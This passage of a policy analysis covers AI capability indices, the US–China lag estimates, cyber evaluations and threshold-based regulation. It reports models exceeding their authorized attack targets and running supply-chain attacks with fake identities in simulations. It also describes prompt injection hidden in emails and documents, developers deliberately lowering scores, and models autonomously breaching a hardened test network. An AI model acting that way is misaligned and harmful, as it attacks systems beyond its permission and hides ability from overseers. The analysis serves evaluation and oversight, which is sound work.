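To express a gap in months, an evaluator has to compare a model's score with frontier scores over time. CAISI counts a model as part of a country's frontier if it outscores every earlier model from that country. It then fits a straight line to each country's frontier and measures how far apart the lines are in time.

The evaluator could also look for the American model with the closest score, but an exact match is unlikely. Measuring from the last American model that scored below the Chinese one makes the lag too long, and measuring from the first that scored above it makes the lag too short. By this method, scaling01 put Kimi K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind on the ECI, and between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind on the AA Index. The trend lines give longer lags of 6.1 months on the ECI and 2.9 months on the AA Index. Trend lines are less sensitive to a single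 release, but they can hide a real change in pace.

These are all backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's present score. A forward-looking lag measures how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present score. If both sides improve in a straight line,

backward-looking lag = gap / leader's speed,

forward-looking lag = gap / follower's speed.

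Suppose the gap is 8 ECI points, the leader gains 16 points a year and the follower gains 12. The follower is 6 months behind if we measure back to when the leader had the follower's current score, and 8 months behind if we measure forward to when the follower will reach the leader's current score. The second figure is a forecast and will be wrong if the follower speeds up or runs short of chips.

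scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview on the ECI in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it (90% interval about 9 to 14 months). That is almost twice the backward-looking lag, partly because Mythos Preview was an exceptional model. Including it raised the estimate of Anthropic's progress from 18 ECI points a year to 25. The choice of index matters even more for forecasts. On the AA Index, the trend lines have Chinese models overtaking American ones in 2027, while on the ECI they never catch up.

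The number of months that a point represents also changes along the scale. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was about 8 months old. If GPT-5 scored about 800, American models gained roughly 200 points in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, then another 261 in the next two months or so, with GPT-5.5. A gain of 100 points would therefore have reduced DeepSeek's lag by about three months, but near the top of the scale 100 points represent less than one month of American progress.

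CAISI's 95% interval for DeepSeek V4 Pro is plus or minus 28 points, or a little under a month at the slower pace. This covers only statistical error. Dropping three benchmarks could change the lag by six months, so the choice of benchmarks adds far more uncertainty than statistical error does.

### Later Chinese models

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, so the lag was about 6 months. That is 2 months shorter than the estimated lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it doesn't necessarily mean that China had narrowed the gap.

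However, CAISI had changed the suite, removing ARC-AGI-2, where DeepSeek had done badly, and adding ExploitBench, a test of building software exploits. The two Chinese models also scored nearly the same on the eight benchmarks they shared. With equal weights for cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics, GLM-5.2 averages 69.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 67.3%. This difference is weak evidence that the gap had narrowed, and most of it comes from the cybersecurity benchmark, where DeepSeek's score is imputed.

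The results for Kimi K3, a week or so later, conflicted more sharply. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding. It also beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but none of the 35 covered cybersecurity. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3's aggregate cybersecurity score came from this one benchmark, so its margin of error was wider than for other models. The result is also weak evidence about Kimi K3's ability in coding or mathematics.

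CAISI's next assessment, in September, also covered only cybersecurity. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, an analysis from Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in that field. As of December, GLM-5.3 is still the latest Chinese model on NIST's list of assessments, where the center now appears as CAISSI. The most recent of these estimates to cover overall capability is therefore the 6-month lag for GLM-5.2, which was released in June.

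DeepSeek has published more results that put its models level with American ones. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a September report on a smaller model, gives that model a score of 74.2% on the coding benchmark Deep-SWE, compared with 74.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As with V4 Pro, a near-tie on a benchmark the developer chose to report is weak evidence about the overall gap.

Press estimates in the autumn ranged just as widely. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). A small percentage gap and a long lag can both be correct.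 For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro was only 5 points behind GPT-5.5 on the six benchmarks that separate models poorly, but CAISI placed it 8 months behind the frontier.

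## Using an index in governance decisions

An official drafting export controls may need to know how many months Chinese models lag. An official assessing whether a new model could break into a hospital's network needs information that a general capability score may not contain. The table matches four common decisions to the kind of measure each one needs.

| Decision | What the official needs to know | Suitable measure | Main risk |
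|---|---|---|---|
| Which new models to examine first | Roughly how strong each model is, soon after release | General average, plus domain scores | Missing a specialist |
| How far open-weight models, or another country's, lag | When the leaders had the same ability in the field that matters | Domain score, compared with earlier models | Borrowing a lag from a different field |
| Whether a model has crossed a danger threshold | Whether it can do a particular dangerous thing at all | Maximum: the best result on the hardest relevant tests, with safeguards off | Letting weak results elsewhere hide a strong one |
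| Whether AI is speeding up AI research | Whether progress has sped up, and why | Trend, plus direct evidence from inside the companies | Crediting AI with a change that has another cause |

### A four-point gap and a hardened network

Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch AI at first scored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 on the ECI and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, at 166. At the pace Epoch measured for reasoning models, 4 points is a little over three months of progress.

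Zero Energy, a simulated company network, is the hardest cybersecurity test that UK AISI has built. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

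Each model began on a machine with network access but no login credentials. It had to recover a scrambled administrator password that would give it control of the research division's Windows computers. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the models received only this goal. UK AISI's earlier simulated networks contained a weak path for the model to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has no such path, because it is meant to test whether a model can discover one by itself. The Astra models ran experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

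The conditions favored the attacker. UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Automated protection software was running, but nobody, human or AI, responded to the attack. Some Windows protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems had only the security updates available before September 2026. An error in a router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip the outer machines. The network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. The result therefore doesn't show that either Astra model could break into a real company with an alert security team. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, presumably with the same advantages.

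This contrast is much larger than the ECI scores would suggest. With 11 successes in 11 runs, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6 Astra's true success rate is at least 76%. If it is exactly 76%, and success on this test rises with ECI score as steeply as it does on ARC-AGI, a model scoring 4 points lower should succeed about 58% of the time. By October, Mantell and Stewart put Astra's score at 169. If GPT-5.6 Sol's score stayed at 162, the gap would be 7 points, and Sol's expected success rate would still be 42%. The rise would have to be about five times as steep as on ARC-AGI for a 4-point gap to bring the weaker model's expected rate below 5%.

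Part of the explanation is that the general ECI includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* acknowledges, so a jump in hacking ability barely affects it. Irregular, a security testing firm that worked with OpenAI, found other evidence of such a jump. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The odds of solving a challenge therefore rose 3.5-fold, compared with the 2.3-fold rise that a 4-point gap implies on ARC-AGI. Small improvements also have a larger effect on long tasks, such as attacking a network, which takes many steps.

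### Why a threshold needs a maximum

A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in two ways. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help. Or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Neither criterion depends on how well the model does physics or office work.

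An average can rank a dangerous model below a less dangerous one because it also counts abilities unrelated to the danger. Suppose model A scores 60 in each of ten domains, while model B scores 95 in cybersecurity and 50 in the other nine. A has the higher average, since B's is only 54.5. But if a score of 90 or more in any domain is dangerous, only B is dangerous. An evaluator would see this by checking each model's highest score.

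A maximum is more vulnerable to luck than an average. If an evaluator runs 20 tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The evaluator should therefore repeat any test that gives an alarming result, as UK AISI did. But requiring a model to succeed in most runs would be a mistake, because an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds in only 10% of runs has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. Twenty runs would cost about $3,400 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost.

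The best measured result is also only a lower limit on what a model can do. UK AISI noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results. Because of this uncertainty, OpenAI asked before Astra's release whether it could rule out the Critical level, and concluded from preliminary tests that it couldn't. In December, UK AISI said its results supported a Critical rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy is fairly close to the second route in OpenAI's definition, since the models devised new attacks on a hardened target from a single goal. One simulated network without defenders is much weaker evidence for the first route, which requires success against many real systems.

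### Scores for one domain

Domain scores partly solve this problem. To calculate one, Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general ECI and re-estimates the AI model's capability using only its results in that domain. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index by 166 to 164. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Someone choosing a model to write software would therefore reach the wrong conclusion from the general scores.

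The general index had so little data on cybersecurity that Epoch added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and refitted the whole index before calculating the Cyber ECI. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported a tie at 171 between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but warned that some models' scores come from only a few tests. The tie is a good reason to run Opus 5.5 on Zero Energy, but we can't tell from it whether Opus 5.5 would succeed, because a domain score is an average. UK AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models so far, and says it expects to test other companies' models.

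Governments have a practical reason to want to know how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. A lag measured on a general capability index is a poor substitute for one measured in cybersecurity.

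| Source | Models | General lag | Cybersecurity lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on simulated networks |
| Epoch AI, May and October 2026 | Leading open-weight models | 4 months | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 overall but matched the later Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, so its lag was shorter in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite. Open-weight models have had an average general lag of four months since January, but Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later reported a longer lag in cybersecurity for GLM-5.3.

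These results don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different models and dates. UK AISI says two closed models released in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. It also warned that the short lag it measured for GLM-5.2 didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. If the lag had grown by October, as Epoch's figure suggests, an official who assumed in July that it would stay at four months would have underestimated the time available to prepare.

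Results also depend on the type of test within a domain. UK AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro comparable on short tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier at release. UK AISI treats its simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but they are more relevant to an official worried about automated attacks.

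### Using a trend to judge AI research

If AI systems begin to do much of the work of improving AI, progress could speed up sharply, and a company might need stronger security before that happens. A single score can't show whether progress is speeding up, so Anthropic looks at the trend in its own version of the ECI. According to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's notes on Epoch AI, this version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.

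His page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the calculation. As in Epoch's tests for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines and divides the later slope by the earlier one, but it puts the break at a particular earlier model. The ratio is subject to the limits of the scale, and a recent slope can also depend heavily on one release. Suppose progress was 14 points a year before the break, and the best score has since risen by 10.5 points in six months, which is 21 points a year and gives a ratio of 1.5. If the newest score is 3 points too high, the true rise is 7.5 points, or 15 a year, and the ratio is 1.07.

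Other companies can't train on the internal benchmarks, which is an advantage, but few shared results connect them to the public data. Older models' scores depend mostly on public tests and newer models' scores on internal ones, so this weak link could stretch one part of the scale more than the other and distort the ratio of the two slopes. Stretching the whole scale equally would not affect the ratio, but if only the internal part were stretched by 20%, perfectly steady progress would produce a ratio of 1.2. Outsiders can't check for this without the internal results, so Anthropic could let an independent evaluator repeat the calculation.

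Even a correct ratio doesn't identify the cause. Progress can speed up because a company bought more computing power or hired more people. It can also stay steady while AI helps a great deal. If AI makes researchers 50% more productive but each advance takes 50% more work, the slope doesn't change. A company that wants to know how much AI contributes has to measure that directly, for example by giving similar research projects to teams with and without the newest model and comparing their results.

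Epoch's domain scores can't show whether software engineering has improved faster than other domains, which would be useful to know because AI research depends on software engineering. The method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so a domain score can reveal a sudden jump by one model but not a difference in long-term growth.

### How laws pick out powerful models

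Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models need extra rules. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's frontier AI law, signed in 2025, set its threshold at 10²⁶.

Training compute has become a poor proxy for capability as training has grown more efficient. Epoch's May 2026 data include both compute and capability figures for some models. The compute figures are estimates, and Epoch labels the one for Grok 4 speculative.

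| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

The EU's compute threshold covers GPT-4 but not DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 20 points higher with a fifth of the compute. Only Grok 4 is above California's threshold, although Kimi K2.5 matched its score with about a ninetieth of the compute.

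Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, and the criteria it must consider include benchmarks and other evaluations of capability. The Act doesn't name a benchmark or index, but an index would fit its wording quite well because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. One way to make that definition precise would be to set a cutoff, such as a score within 10 points of the leading model's.

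Compute has an advantage over any index because a developer can estimate compute before training begins. An index score requires testing the finished model, and by then the developer may already be using the model internally.

Other rules depend on how a developer releases a model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for cyber-risk reviews covers certain closed frontier models but apparently no open-weight ones so far. If so, it would not cover GLM-5.3, although that model's Cyber ECI is 3 points above that of the closed model GPT-5.4.

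### When a score has legal consequences

Developers now have good reason to want high scores, because they attract customers. If a score above a certain threshold brought burdensome duties, a developer whose model was near the threshold would want a lower score. Most of index makers' protections, such as private questions, are meant to catch scores that are too high.

A developer can easily lower its model's score in some cases. On benchmarks with a slope of 0.1, a model that scores 61% instead of 70% loses 4 ECI points, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the developer had trained it to do worse. A developer could also withhold results or limit outside testing. The ECI requires four usable scores, so a model with three would have no index score, and a rule based on the index might not apply to it.

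A more worrying response would be to build specialized models. Epoch AI acknowledges that these can get low general scores, so a rule that used only the general score would favor them, including some of the most dangerous ones.

A model can also cross the line without anyone cheating, because Epoch's estimate of its score can change. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 in Lee's analysis and 166 by October 23. With a legal line at 165, that change would have created new duties for Anthropic even though the model was the same. The uncertainty in a score can be larger than this two-point change. In the May data, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, with an interval from 155.4 to 165.8. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a model counts as above the line when its score is above it, or only when its whole interval is.

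Some of these problems have workable solutions. A law could specify a frozen version of the index, so that later refits don't affect a model's status. A public body could run the tests itself and give the model extra training on similar tasks. If the model's scores then jumped implausibly, the developer may have been hiding its ability. The body could also audit randomly chosen models that score below the threshold. If each model had a one-in-five chance of selection, a developer that deliberately lowered three models' scores would have a 49% chance of at least one being audited.

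Companies have much more reason to manipulate a score that alone determines whether they may release a product than one that only leads to further tests. It would be safer to examine any model that exceeds either a compute threshold or an index threshold, since a developer would then have to get around both. An index is reasonable as one trigger for examination, but the evidence is too weak to make it the sole legal test.

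### Safeguards, conduct, access and cost

A capability index estimates how well a model can do the tasks it attempts. The harm a model causes also depends on whether it refuses dangerous requests, how it behaves when nobody asks for harm, who can use it and what it costs to run. The next table adds OpenAI's own results on the first two factors. The refusal figures come from tests with requests designed to get around safeguards. The figures for the second factor come from a test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it attacks anything beyond the target it has permission to attack.

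| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| General ECI, early score | 162 | 166 |
| Broke into Zero Energy | Never | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Refused disallowed cyber requests | 59% | 91.5% |
| Went beyond its authorized target | 48% | 0% |

Astra is the more capable attacker, but in these tests it was also better guarded and better behaved. An index that rose with capability and fell with good safeguards could give both models the same score and hide both differences. It is better to report capability and safeguards separately.

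A model's conduct can also vary from one test to another. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. That result is compatible with the 0% in OpenAI's test because the situations were different. A regulator who saw only one of these figures would get a misleading picture of the model.

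CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is a good example of reporting capabilities and safeguards separately. CAISI measured the American models' capabilities with their system-level safeguards off, then turned them on for the safeguard tests. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved building exploits. CAISI also tried to hijack the model by hiding instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. Publicly known attacks never succeeded, but when CAISI searched for new ones, GLM-5.2 resisted less well than the closed American models.

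These safeguard results mean less for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can remove its refusals. The developer can't monitor private copies, ban their users or withdraw the model later. Two models with the same ECI can therefore pose quite different risks if only one is open.

Price determines how many people can use a capability, and how often. UK AISI estimated the cost of a long simulated attack at $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, although each attempt would probably get less far. Models with the same score can also differ in price. In one comparison, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra cost $7.09 a task, about 40% less than Claude Fable 5.1.

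### Triage before testing

The best argument for using a general index in governance is that its scores are available quickly, while specific tests are slow to build. UK AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, and two models solved it on their first attempt. It published the results on December 1, whereas Artificial Analysis had published scores for GPT-6 Astra by September 9. An evaluator with a small staff can't build a new network for each release, but it can use a score to decide which models to test first. Running even existing tests on every model would be expensive. Twelve runs for each of the 264 models that Epoch lists would cost about $530,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, excluding staff time, and most of that money would be spent on models with no realistic chance of success.

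A score used to decide which models to test for dangerous capabilities doesn't need to be very accurate. An error of 3 points could change which model ranks first, but it would rarely make a frontier model look too weak to test. Missing a dangerous model is usually worse than testing a harmless one, so the evaluator should set a low threshold and accept some unnecessary tests.

The evaluator should also use domain scores, because some models have no general score. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a Cyber ECI but no general ECI, so a list based on the general index would leave it out. A large jump from a developer's previous model is another reason to test the new model, even if it doesn't have the highest score.

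The threshold for a dangerous capability should be a fixed score instead of a distance from the leading model. On the Cyber ECI, GLM-5.3 was 11 points behind the leaders in October, so a rule that covered only models within 10 points of them would have missed it. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 had used security fixes that hadn't yet reached users to build working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. A fixed threshold of 155 would have marked GLM-5.3 for testing, and would continue to do so however far the leading models advanced.
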